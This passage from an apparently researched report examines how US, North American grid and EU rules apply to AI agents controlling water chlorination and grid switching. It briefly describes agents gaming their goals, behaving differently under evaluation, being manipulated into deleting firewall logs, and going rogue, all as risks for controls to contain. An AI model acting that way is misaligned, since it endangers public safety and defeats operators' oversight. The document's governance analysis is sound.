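A US waterworks therefore cannot breach the principles, whatever its agent does. Ignoring them could still be costly, since a court or an insurer might use them to judge whether the utility took reasonable care. The useful question for the utility with the chlorine agent is whether the agencies' advice supports running the agent.

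### Four principles for AI in OT

The agencies organise their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider its use in OT, establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and failsafes.

Understanding AI includes knowing that operators who rely on it may misread its output or lose the skill to run the plant by hand. The agencies recommend training operators to check AI output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. At the waterworks, an operator who doubted the agent's setpoint could test a water sample.

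Before buying an AI system, an owner should ask whether an established technology would do the job. This matters for the chlorine agent because a conventional controller can already adjust the dose for flow and water temperature, and an engineer can read its control logic. The agencies illustrate the assessment with a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and has to cut downtime by 25% and maintenance costs by 15%. A utility that set similar targets in advance would find out whether its agent was worth the risk.

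The governance advice covers roles, audits and testing. Owners should test an AI system on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic non-production systems, and only then on the working plant. They should also demand more from suppliers, because some OT devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. A supplier should disclose where its models run, warn customers if it finds that the AI can give improper advice, and let the operator disable AI features. The agencies' terms do not include advance notice of model updates, although this is the term that the owner of a supplier-hosted agent would probably need most.

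### Language models and safety decisions

CISA's table of AI uses by Purdue level mentions AI agents only at levels 4 and 5, where they might improve business processes. Examples at the lower levels include small pre-trained models that run inside some modern field controllers and help with tasks such as load balancing. The table only gives examples of "established and potential" uses, so it does not prohibit an agent at level 2, though one would be unusual by the agencies' standards.

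CISA and its partner agencies conclude that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because it can fabricate plausible information and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone. By safety they mean physical safety, so the advice covers decisions that could injure people or damage equipment.

It is debatable whether choosing a chlorine setpoint is a safety decision. Disinfection is meant to prevent illness, so a language model that chooses the chlorine level seems to make a safety decision 288 times a day. The utility could reply that its engineers made the safety decision when they set the limits at 0.6 and 1.5 mg/L, and that the agent only chooses among values they already consider safe.

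That reply works if every value in the range is safe in all conditions, but not if 0.6 mg/L is enough in winter and leaves the most distant taps unprotected in a hot August. The agent would then have to recognise the difference. The utility could narrow the range in summer, or let the agent schedule the pumps and leave chlorine to a conventional controller.

### Passive AI, active AI and changes to the model

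The December principles treat change differently for passive and active AI systems. Passive systems only make recommendations, which owners can feed into their existing change management, so levels A and B need no new procedure. Active systems influence control directly, and CISA urges caution with them because problems can escalate before operators notice. The agencies also advise owners to limit AI's active control when no human is in the loop, partly because AI may respond too slowly for the process.

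They even consider AI that updates control logic (level D), for which they suggest safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors, or state changes that give a person a chance to intervene. At the waterworks, the old dosing logic might take over again if an analyser that the agent cannot influence measured chlorine below 0.7 mg/L. The plant might also wait for an operator's consent before switching to any mode that the agent had rewritten. These safeguards are weaker than Singapore's ban on unauthorised changes to programme code, because an operator who can stop new logic may not have reviewed it.

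The agencies say less about changes to the AI itself. They recommend continuously refining models with new OT data, for example to reduce false alarms, and validating them in simulation before deployment. They do not specify who should authorise these model updates. Since they want owners to integrate AI in the same way as any new OT system, a model update presumably needs the same approval as a new version of the SCADA software. An owner who updated models continuously would soon overwhelm that approval process.

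### Records, data flows and fallbacks

The oversight advice starts with an inventory of AI components and the components that rely on them. For example, an engineer who wants to switch off an AI agent that manages chlorination can see from the inventory that the dosing loop takes its setpoint from that agent.

Owners should also maintain a known good state, or thresholds for safe behaviour, so they can tell when to restore a system from backup. For an agent, a sensible backup would include the model, instructions, tool versions and memory, because restoring the server alone could bring back the same faulty agent.

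Logs should record the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity distinct from ordinary user and machine identifiers. This requires slightly more than a separate account, because an investigator who sees a write from "service account 14" may not know that an agent made it. A recognisable AI identity would make that clear immediately.

The agencies prefer that data be pushed out of the OT network to the AI, so that the AI has no standing access to the plant. Like Singapore's one-way data flow, this approach suits levels A and B, but a level C agent would have to run inside the plant.

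Every AI-enabled process should have a failsafe that reverts to conventional automation or manual control, and owners should decide in advance how poor the AI's performance must be to trigger it. Reverting is easy for chlorine dosing, because the loop can return to a setpoint of 1.0 mg/L. It is harder for a utility whose agent has coordinated the pumps and reservoirs for five years, because the operators who knew the old pumping schedule may have left.

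The agencies admit that AI standards for OT are lacking. Current international standards mostly suit AI in IT, and AI systems may fail the strict safety certifications that infrastructure requires. CISA lists three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, and advises owners to evaluate whether current AI standards apply to their OT. It also considers it unclear whether explainability tools, which try to show why a model made a decision, are good enough for OT. Owners should still verify that their AI meets OT performance and safety regulations, so for now they will have to design much of the testing themselves.

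### The 2026 guidance on agents

The May 2026 guidance is about agents built on language models. ASD's ACSC and its partners wrote it partly for infrastructure owners, but they describe its subject as agents in IT environments and refer readers to the December principles for AI governance in OT. Neither guide covers the waterworks agent well, because the December principles contain little about agents and the May guidance contains little about plants. An owner can still apply most of the May advice to a plant, taking some care where a plant differs from an office.

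The agencies sort the dangers into five kinds of risk. The waterworks examples in the table are illustrative.

| Risk | What can go wrong | In the waterworks |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task requires | An agent that needs one setpoint can also stop the pumps |
| Design and configuration | Poor setup leaves old permissions, unvetted components or weak barriers in place | An operator moves the agent to level B, but it can still write setpoints |
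| Behaviour | The agent pursues its goal in an unintended way, or an attacker manipulates it | The agent saves money by keeping chlorine at 0.6 mg/L all summer |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | A forecasting agent invents a demand figure, and the chlorine agent acts on it |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Three agents contributed to a bad setpoint, each with its own partial log |

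Some systems check an agent's permissions only at start-up and then rely on the stored result, a design mistake that deserves particular attention in infrastructure. In the agencies' example, an attacker compromises a third-party scheduling component used by a company's customer support agent, then uses the agent's old permissions to reach functions for managing customer accounts. The agencies recommend verifying identity and authorisation centrally for each request.

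Checking the chlorine agent's permission before every write means 288 checks a day, which software can easily do without a person approving each write. If an operator withdrew the agent's write permission at 14:02, the write at 14:05 would fail. If permission were checked only at start-up, the agent might keep changing the chlorine level until somebody restarted it.

The agencies' broadest and most restrictive advice is that organisations should use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never grant them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Setting chlorine levels for a city is not a low-risk task. Until security practices and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains, which are a large part of the chlorine agent's purpose.

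### Versions, rollback and approval

The May guidance has no change management procedure for agents. The relevant advice is scattered across its lists of best practices, and an owner who collects it will find something for most parts of an agent:

- Tools should come from an approved list that specifies versions, and the owner should regularly verify that they are secure.
- Before the agent acts, the system should compare its current objectives with approved baseline specifications. Cryptographic checks should show whether anyone has altered the task definitions or constraints.
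- The agent should prove cryptographically that it is running the expected, unmodified code.
- Agents may not modify their own privileges, and the owner should log and audit any privilege changes.
- Versioning and rollback should let the owner return to known good behaviour if the agent becomes unpredictable.

This guidance is more useful than the software field in a typical asset inventory because it covers rewritten goals and new tools. It is weaker on memory, which the agencies ask owners to monitor but do not ask them to approve. An agent could pass every code and instruction check while a note in its memory steered it towards low chlorine levels. The agencies also do not set out steps for authorising a model update. Owners can keep versions and roll back, but they must decide for themselves who approves a new model and what tests it needs first.

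Rollback also undoes less in a plant than in an office. If an office agent changes a record wrongly, staff may be able to restore it from a copy. A water utility can take minutes to restore last week's version of the agent that controls chlorine dosing, but the under-treated water is already in the pipes. The utility therefore still needs limits that keep the agent from choosing a bad setpoint in the first place.

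The agencies say that designers or operators, never the agent, must decide when an action needs human consent. They say owners should classify actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and require prior approval for high-impact ones, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. A waterworks could reasonably let the agent adjust chlorine by 0.05 mg/L without approval but require approval for a drop of 0.3 mg/L. It would then also need a rule for six reductions of 0.05 mg/L, which add up to the same drop.

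The agencies also recommend increasing an agent's autonomy gradually and reducing it after failures. A utility could start an agent at level A and move it to level B after a year of good performance. However, ASD's ACSC warns that agents may behave differently during evaluations. A successful trial is therefore weaker evidence of reliability for an agent than for a pump controller, and monitoring has to continue after each increase in autonomy.

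### Inventory and change in CISA's general guides

CISA's *Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals* (2025) are a voluntary minimum for all infrastructure owners. CISA asks for a regularly updated inventory of all assets, including data and software. This definition is broad enough for an owner to list an agent's memory and instructions. In another goal, CISA recommends a list of approved software, with approved versions where feasible. An owner could record the model version there.

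Owners should prevent unauthorised changes, test proposed changes outside production and analyse their effect on security. They should also document the risks of proposed changes and provide guidance on rolling them back. These practices suit model updates well, but CISA plans to revise the goals only every 24 to 36 months. If a supplier updated its model monthly, an agent would go through at least 24 versions between editions, so CISA could hardly use the goals to keep up with particular models.

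CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), a joint guide with four other US departments and agencies, covers zero trust, a stricter approach in which no user or device gains access merely because it is already inside the network. The guide does not discuss AI, but some of its advice fits agents well. For example, owners can set read and write permissions for individual data points inside a field controller, so the chlorine agent could write only its one setpoint.

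In the same guide, CISA advises treating any account as privileged if it can compromise the safety and integrity of the OT environment. An agent whose account is limited to chlorine setpoints could probably do that if its permitted range were wide. Owners in Singapore would benefit from classing such an account as ordinary, but CISA's advice weakens their argument for doing so.

Under the guidance, all changes should go through a formal process in which a review board considers the engineering, safety, physical limits, disruption and maintenance before managers authorise the change. Staff should take a full system backup immediately before and after any configuration change. If each of the agent's 288 daily writes counted as a configuration change, the utility would have to make 576 full backups a day so, as in Singapore, "all changes" can't sensibly include routine setpoint writes.

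CISA considers the relatively static nature of OT an advantage for monitoring, but an owner partly loses that advantage once an agent keeps varying the setpoints. Specification-based detection, which defines valid behaviour in advance, handles this variation better than a statistical baseline does. A water utility can specify which server may send a chlorine setpoint, how often, and between which values, although a hijacked agent could still stay within all these rules.

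### Whether existing frameworks suffice

In the May guidance, the agencies advise organisations to manage AI security within established cybersecurity frameworks instead of treating it as a separate discipline. This advice seems to conflict with their warning, on the same page, that governance mechanisms designed for people do not always work effectively for autonomous agents.

One argument for relying on established frameworks is that an agent is software on a networked computer, so attackers can reach it through the same weaknesses as other software. Those weaknesses are still common. Greig reports attacks on hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states, where many of the affected devices were needlessly connected to the internet, had default passwords or none, or lacked separation from other networks. A special framework for agents would not have helped these utilities, and an agent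 installed on such a network would be exposed to the same weaknesses.

CISA's experience with attackers' agents supports the same conclusion. Its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) describes numerous incidents in which intruders used AI agents to work faster and at greater scale. The attackers' techniques and the vulnerabilities they targeted stayed the same, so CISA recommends familiar defences such as patching promptly and granting minimal permissions. This evidence is less relevant to an owner's own agent, which already has access and does not need to break in.

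Using existing frameworks for AI agents is also practical, because a utility with one inventory, one change record and one incident plan can see how an agent affects the rest of the plant. A separate AI programme would duplicate that work, and each team could assume that the other had checked the agent's permissions. CISA (2026) listed alignment with existing frameworks first among its recommendations when it announced the May guidance.

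The opposing argument is that human governance depends on human qualities that the rules don't mention. The agencies describe an agent with broad write access that installs security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. A human administrator with the same permissions might well have asked why the logs needed to be removed. The organisation had relied on that judgement without listing it as a control.

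Separation of duties has a similar problem. Requiring two people to approve an action works because they seldom make the same mistake at the same time. The agencies suggest approval by multiple agents for actions with moderate stakes, but two agents built on the same model may well make the same mistake. Agents can also act faster than people can monitor them, so a supervisor who could watch a human operator may see an agent's mistake only in the log.

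The agencies' later work also suggests that they consider ordinary incident plans insufficient for rogue AI agents. In October 2026, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for preparing for, handling and reporting incidents with such agents, according to *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026).

The two statements are compatible if the first is about where an owner should manage agents and the second is about which controls it needs there. The utility can add fields for instructions and memory to its existing inventory, and a test for new models to its existing change process. The May guidance supports this approach, since most of its recommendations add to familiar controls. It gives much less support to the claim that existing frameworks are sufficient without changes.

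Owners can easily make such additions under voluntary guidance because they decide how to adapt it. Under a binding code, they can add controls but cannot drop or rewrite a clause that fits agents badly. The advice to use an existing framework is therefore good for a utility's security team, but it doesn't show that a regulator can leave the code unchanged.

### How much authority the guidance supports

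These guides do not legally bar a US water utility from running an agent at any of the four levels. The table shows how well each level fits the agencies' advice.

| Level | Does the advice support it? | What it would take |
|---|---|---|
| A: advise | Yes | Data pushed out of the plant, and operators who can still work without the agent |
| B: propose | Yes | An operator with the time and knowledge to judge each proposal |
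| C: write setpoints | No for a language model that sets chlorine; possibly for a low-risk setpoint or a learning controller | Limits outside the agent, a permission check on every write, and a tested fallback |
| D: edit control logic | Only if the agent drafts and an engineer approves | Full change management before the new logic reaches the plant |

Level A fits the advice best, but exported data still needs protection. CISA warns that process measurements can reveal how a plant behaves and may remain in a model trained on them. A utility that sends years of flow readings to a supplier should agree in the contract whether the supplier may train models on them.

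The agencies' advice and Singapore's Code differ most on Level C. The Code probably permits a narrow version because the owner can authorise a range in advance. The agencies care more about what the agent controls than about how the owner authorised it, and a chlorine setpoint is a poor candidate under both guides. An agent that chooses which of two identical pumps to run each day, to even out wear, would be much easier to defend. A learning controller would avoid the warnings about language models, but the general caution about active control would still apply.

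At level D, the December principles leave some room for AI that updates control logic, but the later guides leave very little. The May guidance calls for human approval before high-impact actions, and the zero-trust guide calls for formal review of all changes. CISA also recommends multi-factor authentication for logic changes on critical systems and notes that physical access often serves as the second factor. In a plant that follows this advice, an agent could write new dosing logic overnight, but the controller would keep running the old version until an engineer reviewed the new one and went to the controller to load it.

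## The NERC CIP standards for the North American power grid

CISA can only advise a US waterworks, but the companies that run the country's high-voltage grid must obey security rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a non-profit organisation, issues these rules as the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards, and most Canadian provinces enforce them under their own laws. The standards specify which changes need authorisation much more exactly than Singapore's Code does. They regulate the computer that hosts an AI agent in detail but hardly regulate the agent's decisions about the grid.

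### Who writes and enforces the standards

Under Section 215 of the Federal Power Act, NERC develops the standards and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US energy regulator, approves them. Industry teams write each standard and the industry votes on it before NERC's board adopts it. NERC then enforces it under FERC's oversight, mostly through regional bodies that carry out audits. FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), the order that approved the latest revisions, notes that FERC can also enforce the standards independently.

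NERC assigns each requirement a risk factor, based on the harm a violation could do, and up to four severity levels, based on how far the owner fell short. Together these set the penalty range. Federal law originally capped penalties at $1 million per violation per day, and inflation adjustments have since raised the cap above $1.5 million. Most violations are far too minor for the maximum penalty. For example, under *CIP-010-5*, the next version of NERC's change management standard, a process that omits authorisation is a "moderate" violation of a medium-risk requirement.

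FERC approved new versions of eleven standards in March 2026, but owners do not have to comply with them until 2028. Six of the standards matter most for an AI agent.

| Version in force | Since | Subject | Approved successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIP-002-5.1a | December 2016 | Which systems the standards cover | CIP-002-7, then CIP-002-8 |
| CIP-004-7 | January 2024 | Staff training, background checks and access | CIP-004-8 |
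| CIP-005-7 | October 2022 | Network boundaries and remote access | CIP-005-8 |
| CIP-007-6 | July 2016 | Ports, patches, logs and accounts | CIP-007-7.1 |
| CIP-010-4 | October 2022 | Change management | CIP-010-5 |
| CIP-013-2 | October 2022 | Suppliers | CIP-013-3 |

### The 15-minute test

Under CIP-002, an owner identifies the computers that could quickly disturb the bulk electric system, which broadly means equipment at 100 kilovolts (kV) or more. Under NERC's glossary, a programmable device qualifies if its loss, degradation or misuse would, within 15 minutes, harm equipment that the grid needs to operate reliably. The 15 minutes start when the device acts wrongly or fails to act when required. The owner may not exclude a device on the grounds that the grid has spare equipment.

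The owner then rates the covered systems as high, medium or low impact. The main control centres of large grid operators are typically high impact, while power plants of 1,500 megawatts or more and substations at 500 kV are medium impact. Low-impact systems have much lighter duties, and CIP-010 exempts owners that have only low-impact systems.

A transmission company might run an agent in a high-impact control centre for its 345 kV network. The agent helps with switching, which means opening and closing breakers to reroute power, isolate a line for repairs or connect equipment. One frequent task is connecting capacitor banks to raise the voltage when demand grows. The four levels of authority are the same as at the waterworks, but they apply to breakers instead of the chlorine setpoint. The agent proposes switching steps at level B and operates the breakers itself at level C.

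Whether an agent that only advises meets the 15-minute test depends on when operators use its advice. If it helps plan next month's repairs, engineers have weeks to find a mistake. During an overload, an operator may follow its advice within a minute or two. The safer reading is that the standards cover an agent that gives real-time advice, even though the advice does no harm until a person acts on it. The guidance attached to CIP-002-5.1a counts alarms among the services that keep the grid reliable, and an alarm system does not open breakers either. Even an agent that does not meet the test comes under many of the same rules if its server sits inside the control centre's protected network.

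Sharing an agent could also change its impact rating. FERC staff published the lessons of their 2026 audits in October. *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings*, an account of the report by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, describes affiliates and suppliers that controlled several companies' generators from a single point. Together, the generators met a medium-impact criterion, but each company had rated itself low. A supplier that ran one agent for a dozen small owners could easily repeat this mistake.

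### How an owner authorises a change

NERC's *Final Draft of CIP-010-5* (2024) sets out the wording of CIP-010-4 alongside its replacement. For high- and medium-impact systems, the version in force starts with a baseline of five items:

- the operating system or firmware, with its version
- commercial or open-source application software that someone intentionally installed, with its version
- custom software
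- network ports that other machines can reach
- security patches

Any change that deviates from this baseline needs authorisation and documentation. If the company upgraded the program that runs its agent from version 3.1 to 3.2, it would go through the following steps:

1. Before the change, engineers identify which security controls under CIP-005 and CIP-007 the upgrade could affect, such as logging or the list of open ports.
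2. They verify the identity of the software's source and the integrity of the file, if the supplier provides a way to do so.
3. Because the control centre is high impact, they also test the upgrade where technically feasible, normally in an environment that models the baseline.
4. Someone with the authority to do so approves the upgrade, and the company keeps the record.
5. After installation, engineers check that the security controls still work and document the result.
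6. The company updates the baseline within 30 days.

Owners of high-impact systems must also check for changes to the baseline at least once every 35 days, and document and investigate any unauthorised changes. This monitoring requirement does not apply to medium-impact systems.

The five baseline items do not include opening a breaker. The agent could switch capacitor banks 40 times a day without a change record, so the question in Singapore of whether a setpoint write counts as one of "all changes" does not arise here.

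### Weights, instructions and memory

A model's weights belong in the baseline only if the company classifies them as software. This is reasonable for a model file on the company's own server, because the file has a supplier and a version. If the company trained the model itself, it could record the model as custom software. But the company could also classify the weights as data and list only the program that loads them. If the supplier hosts the model elsewhere, a model update changes nothing on the company's machine.

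The agent's instructions are harder to fit into the five items. A company might list them as custom software because they resemble a script, but an auditor would probably not object if the company treated them as an ordinary setting. The agent's memory does not match any of the five items. NERC's glossary counts the data in a device as part of the device, so the company has to protect the memory, but it does not have to record or authorise what the agent adds to it.

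In September 2026, Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warned of the same gap. A supplier can change how an AI tool behaves without changing the baseline, so the owner's change process may not detect it. For the same reason, the 35-day check could miss an attacker's changes to the agent's instructions.

Network monitoring may help a little. CIP-015, a newer standard, covers monitoring inside the protected network. *A Tale of Two Baselines* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 2025) points out that "baseline" in this standard means normal traffic, a different sense from the one in CIP-010. A system that learned this traffic could notice the agent contacting an unfamiliar substation, but not a harmful command sent to a familiar one.

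### Background checks for software

CIP-004-7 requires training and a background check covering seven years of criminal history before anyone receives electronic access to a high-impact system. Software can meet neither requirement. The owner must also authorise access according to need, verify every quarter that everyone with access has an authorisation record, and remove a dismissed employee's access within 24 hours.

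CIP-004 could be amended to let agents qualify for access as staff do, but a February 2026 commentary on Energy Central, a power industry website, rejects this idea. It argues that nobody can definitively audit a large language model or fix its faults, so an agent should never control a system that operates or monitors the grid.

The commentary is right about CIP-004, but an amendment is probably unnecessary. The standards already let computers exchange data and commands without treating each one as a person, and an agent can reasonably count as part of such a system. The commentary's wider conclusion is too strong for narrow tasks, where ordinary, auditable software can limit which capacitor banks the agent switches.

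CIP-004 remains relevant even if the company treats the agent as software, because people give the agent instructions. An employee without authorisation could ask the agent for a substation's protection settings, or get it to open a breaker there. Either way, the employee would gain access without an account on the system. The company therefore needs to restrict who may instruct the agent, and to check each person's authorisation before the agent answers or acts.

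According to Ampyx Cyber, FERC audit staff have already found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks subject to CIP. Owners generally controlled the tools, but differed in how they handled the tools' access to systems and protected information. The staff linked this finding to the three requirements in CIP-004-7 on authorising access, revoking it and protecting information. Ampyx Cyber's October follow-up, *AI Change Control and NERC CIP*, discusses which updates should make an owner reopen an access approval or an impact rating. An update that gives an agent a tool for reading protected files would be a good reason to review its access, and the impact rating would also need review if the tool could operate breakers.

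### Network access and suppliers

CIP-005-7 requires the owner to block all traffic across the protected network's boundary unless the owner has recorded a reason to allow it. A person who connects remotely must go through an intermediate system and use multi-factor authentication. But NERC's definition of interactive remote access excludes communication between systems, so an agent that sends commands automatically does not need a second factor. This avoids the difficulty in Singapore, where an agent might have to store both of its secrets on one server, though it also means a stolen key might be enough to impersonate the agent.

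Under a different rule, an owner must be able to see when a supplier has an active remote connection, including one between systems, and must be able to disable it. This would apply to a supplier-hosted agent with a link into the control centre. Singapore's clause is stricter because it requires outside parties to be on site and supervised.

The rules in CIP-007-6 fit the agent's server better than the model. The owner must close unneeded ports, log security events and identify who may use shared accounts. It must also evaluate new security patches every 35 days, then apply them or plan other protection within another 35. If a supplier released a model update to make the agent harder to hijack, the owner might have to treat the update as a security patch, although the standard has no guidance on testing how the new model switches equipment.

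An owner could close some of the gaps through procurement. CIP-013-2 requires a plan for buying systems that covers incident notices, known vulnerabilities, software integrity and remote access by suppliers. The plan does not have to cover notice of changes in a model's behaviour, but the owner can add this. FERC staff have also asked owners to examine outside providers more closely. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025) lists due diligence on third parties among the lessons from the previous round of audits.

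### The revision for virtual machines

The owners had difficulty with frequent automatic changes even before AI agents. A virtual machine is a software version of a physical computer, and one server can run many of them. A container packages a single application so it can start on any suitable machine. Management software might start a database on one server in the morning and on another in the afternoon. A virtual machine might stay off for months, then automatically install its missing patches when it next starts.

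Under CIP-010-4, each such event could require the owner to update a baseline within 30 days. NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for Reliability Standard CIP-010-5* (2024), which gives the drafting team's reasons but is not binding, concludes that keeping the baseline up to date "is not a security objective". The team considered the rule's purpose to be authorising changes that affect security.

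CIP-010-5 therefore drops the five-item list and the phrase "baseline configuration". The owner must instead define and authorise the changes that "alter the behavior of one or more cyber security controls" serving CIP-005 or CIP-007. A new password policy counts, but a user's new password does not, because the policy still works as before. NERC's other examples include software updates, firewall changes and new logging settings. Owners may keep using baselines if they find them useful. The drafting team decided against a longer fixed list because it would need revising whenever the technology changed.

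The most important wording for an agent is in NERC's examples of acceptable evidence, which include "change records authorizing systems to automate changes". An owner can therefore approve the system that makes the changes instead of approving each change. The drafting team describes how this could work with a network segment isolated from grid systems. A virtual machine starts there while software compares its patches and virus protection with a policy that an administrator has set. If the machine falls short, the software can instruct it to repair itself and then check it again. The machine joins the working network only after it passes.

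Owners that use automation must still verify that the altered security controls work, though a program may do the verifying. In high-impact systems, they must also test changes before using them in production, unless exceptional circumstances apply. The standard sets no deadline for authorisation because the drafting team wanted to allow emergency repairs that staff authorise afterwards. Owners should not treat this as permission for an agent to routinely act first and seek approval later.

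### What FERC decided

NERC's standards committee sent out the request for this revision in March 2016. The industry first voted on a draft of CIP-010-5 in early 2021, and four more drafts and ballots followed before the final ballot in April 2024. NERC asked FERC to approve the revision that July. FERC proposed approving it in September 2025 and did so on 19 March 2026, about ten years after the project began.

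The new standards become mandatory on 1 July 2028, the start of the first quarter to begin at least 24 months after the order took effect on 26 May 2026. Folkerth, in *The Lighthouse*, a series by the regional enforcement body ReliabilityFirst, gives the same date for another standard in the package. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives 1 April, but that is less than 24 months after the order took effect. Owners may switch early at six, 12 or 18 months after that date, so the first opportunity came in late November 2026.

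FERC approved all eleven standards but objected to NERC's use of the phrase "per system capability". The existing rules let an owner apply for an exception when compliance is technically infeasible. The new phrase would instead let owners decide for themselves that a device could not comply and choose another protection. NERC gave the example of a "black box" device with few settings. The phrase also appears in six requirements that previously allowed no exception.

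FERC agreed that the approval process was slow and that old equipment still needed exceptions. But without that process, neither FERC nor NERC would have known how many exceptions owners were taking, or why, until an audit. FERC therefore allowed owners to take exceptions without approval, on condition that NERC sets clear criteria, requires owners to report each exception and gives FERC an annual summary. NERC must also make clear that owners who take an exception have to find alternative protection.

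An AI model is a black box in its own way, but the exception would not help the owner of an agent much because the requirement to authorise changes has no such exception. The order also does not address agents in the cloud. The equipment maker GE Vernova asked FERC to address cloud deployment, and FERC replied that the subject was outside the scope of the proceeding.

### A precedent for AI agents

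The table compares how the two versions apply to events in a switching agent's lifecycle. The answers are interpretations, and an owner could set stricter rules.

| Event | Authorisation under CIP-010-4? | Authorisation under CIP-010-5? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner installs a new model file | Yes, if it lists the model as software | Probably, because software updates are among NERC's examples |
| The supplier replaces a model it hosts | Probably not | Probably not |
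| An engineer rewords the agent's goal | Probably not | Only if this alters a security control |
| The agent adds a note to its memory | No | Only if this alters a security control |
| A new tool opens a network port on the server | Yes | Yes |
| The agent changes a firewall rule | Only if a baseline item changes | Yes |
| The agent opens a breaker | No | No |

The revision sets a useful precedent by separating authorisation from paperwork about individual changes. A regulator accepted that a person can approve an automatic process in advance, and that software can then make and verify the changes. The wording does not exclude AI agents, so a company could plausibly authorise one to install patches on control centre machines, provided that separate software tested the result.

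It is a weaker precedent for an agent that decides how to run the grid. In NERC's example, an administrator writes the policy and anyone can check whether a machine has the required patches. It is much harder to check whether the agent was right to open a particular breaker, because the answer depends on the weather, demand and the state of every other line. The new objective is also broader than the old list only in the security controls it covers. If an engineer told the agent to put lower energy losses ahead of spare capacity, its switching might change completely without altering any control that CIP-010-5 protects.

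The time it takes to make a standard is another reason for caution. A rule for agents that took as long as the virtual machine project to write, approve and bring into force would not bind owners until 2039. That project was unusually slow, though, partly because it covered so many standards and definitions. FERC can speed up NERC's work by ordering a specific change. It ordered an extension of CIP-015 in June 2025, and Dragos' *FERC Approves NERC CIP-015-2* reported the extension's approval in 2026.

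### What NERC and FERC have published on AI

NERC has examined AI in control rooms but has not yet turned its findings into CIP requirements. The American Public Power Association, which represents community-owned utilities, has summarised a NERC white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time operations. The summary notes the rapid growth of research and commercial products and the increasing complexity of the power system, both of which make such tools attractive.

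Grid operators often plan to use AI only for advice. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a paper by the operator of most of the Texas grid, describes machine learning that gives operators insights and recommendations so that they can decide faster. This use is level A or B, but the tools would probably meet the 15-minute test because operators need to decide quickly.

NERC followed with a broader roadmap in January 2026. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter February 2026* (2026) describes the roadmap's aim as keeping the CIP framework "adaptive and effective" while the grid changes. The letter also includes a forecast that summer peak demand will grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, mostly because of new data centres for AI and the digital economy, which gives NERC another pressing interest in AI.

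FERC's most specific contribution is its 2026 audit lesson on AI tools. The lesson is advisory, but it still matters because it shows owners where auditors will look. Its focus on access is limiting, because an agent with fully authorised access can still recommend a bad switching step.

### How far a switching agent could go

The CIP standards are less strict than Singapore's Code at level C and less protective at level D. The verdicts below apply if the company runs the agent on its own server inside the protected network.

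| Level | Could an owner run it lawfully? | Would it be safe? |
|---|---|---|
| A: advise | Yes | Yes, if operators can check the advice in time |
| B: propose | Yes | Yes, if an operator really judges each step |
| C: execute switching | Probably | For capacitor banks within firm limits, but not yet for transmission lines |
| D: edit control logic | Probably, with authorisation and testing | Only if an engineer reviews every edit |

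Levels A and B mainly require the owner to classify the server correctly and control who can question the agent. Grid operators may have less time to review the agent's proposals than waterworks operators do. If a line is overloaded and the agent proposes five switching steps, an operator with three minutes has 36 seconds for each. The company should test the agent on such emergencies and have operators rehearse them without it.

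The lack of a CIP rule against automatic switching matters at level C because the grid already depends on such switching. CIP-010 covers systems that disconnect 300 megawatts or more of demand "without human operator initiation" to prevent a wider failure. Other NERC standards still apply. PER-003-2 requires certified operators in real-time control positions, so an agent could assist the staff on a shift but not replace them.

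Lawful switching can still be dangerous. Two lines may each be safe to disconnect alone, but disconnecting both may leave a city without enough power. A separate program could calculate how each action an AI agent proposes would affect the whole network and block any that would overload another line. Capacitor banks are a better place to start using agents, because the company can limit the number of operations and have field controllers reject any that would push the voltage out of range.

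Level D shows the weakness of a rule built around security controls. Under CIP-010-4, new control logic is plausibly custom software, so an agent's edits would need authorisation. Under CIP-010-5, the company might argue that an edit changed only how equipment behaves, not any security control. Another standard, PRC-027-1, requires a review of new settings for the protection systems that disconnect faulty lines, but it does not cover every field controller. As in Singapore, the safe arrangement is for the agent only to draft the logic for an engineer, even where the CIP standards would allow a less strict one.

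## The EU's NIS2 directive and the IEC 62443 standards

NERC lists the kinds of change that grid owners must authorise, whereas the European Union's main cybersecurity law leaves most of that decision to the owner. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually known as NIS2, specifies the subjects that security measures must cover but seldom prescribes a method. Many OT owners fill in the detail from IEC 62443, a family of international standards for securing industrial control systems. Such broad wording covers an AI agent fairly easily, but an owner or auditor may not be able to tell from it whether a particular agent is safe enough.

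### Essential and important entities

NIS2 is a directive, so each EU member state has to turn it into national law, a step called transposition. The waterworks with the chlorine agent would therefore have to follow a Dutch or a German statute, and the requirements can differ between them because Article 5 of NIS2 sets only a minimum. Member states had until October 2024 to pass their laws, but in early 2026 Linklaters' *EU to revamp cyber legislation* (2026) still described transposition as incomplete.

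ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, counts 18 critical sectors under NIS2, including energy, transport, health and drinking water. The directive mainly applies to organisations of at least medium size, roughly 50 employees or more. Large organisations in the most critical sectors are "essential entities", and most of the others are "important entities". A waterworks with 300 employees would be essential, because organisations with 250 or more employees count as large.

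Essential and important entities have the same security duties, but authorities can inspect an essential entity at any time, while they generally act against an important one only after signs of a problem. A small waterworks can also come under the directive if disrupting its service could significantly affect public health.

### What Article 21 requires

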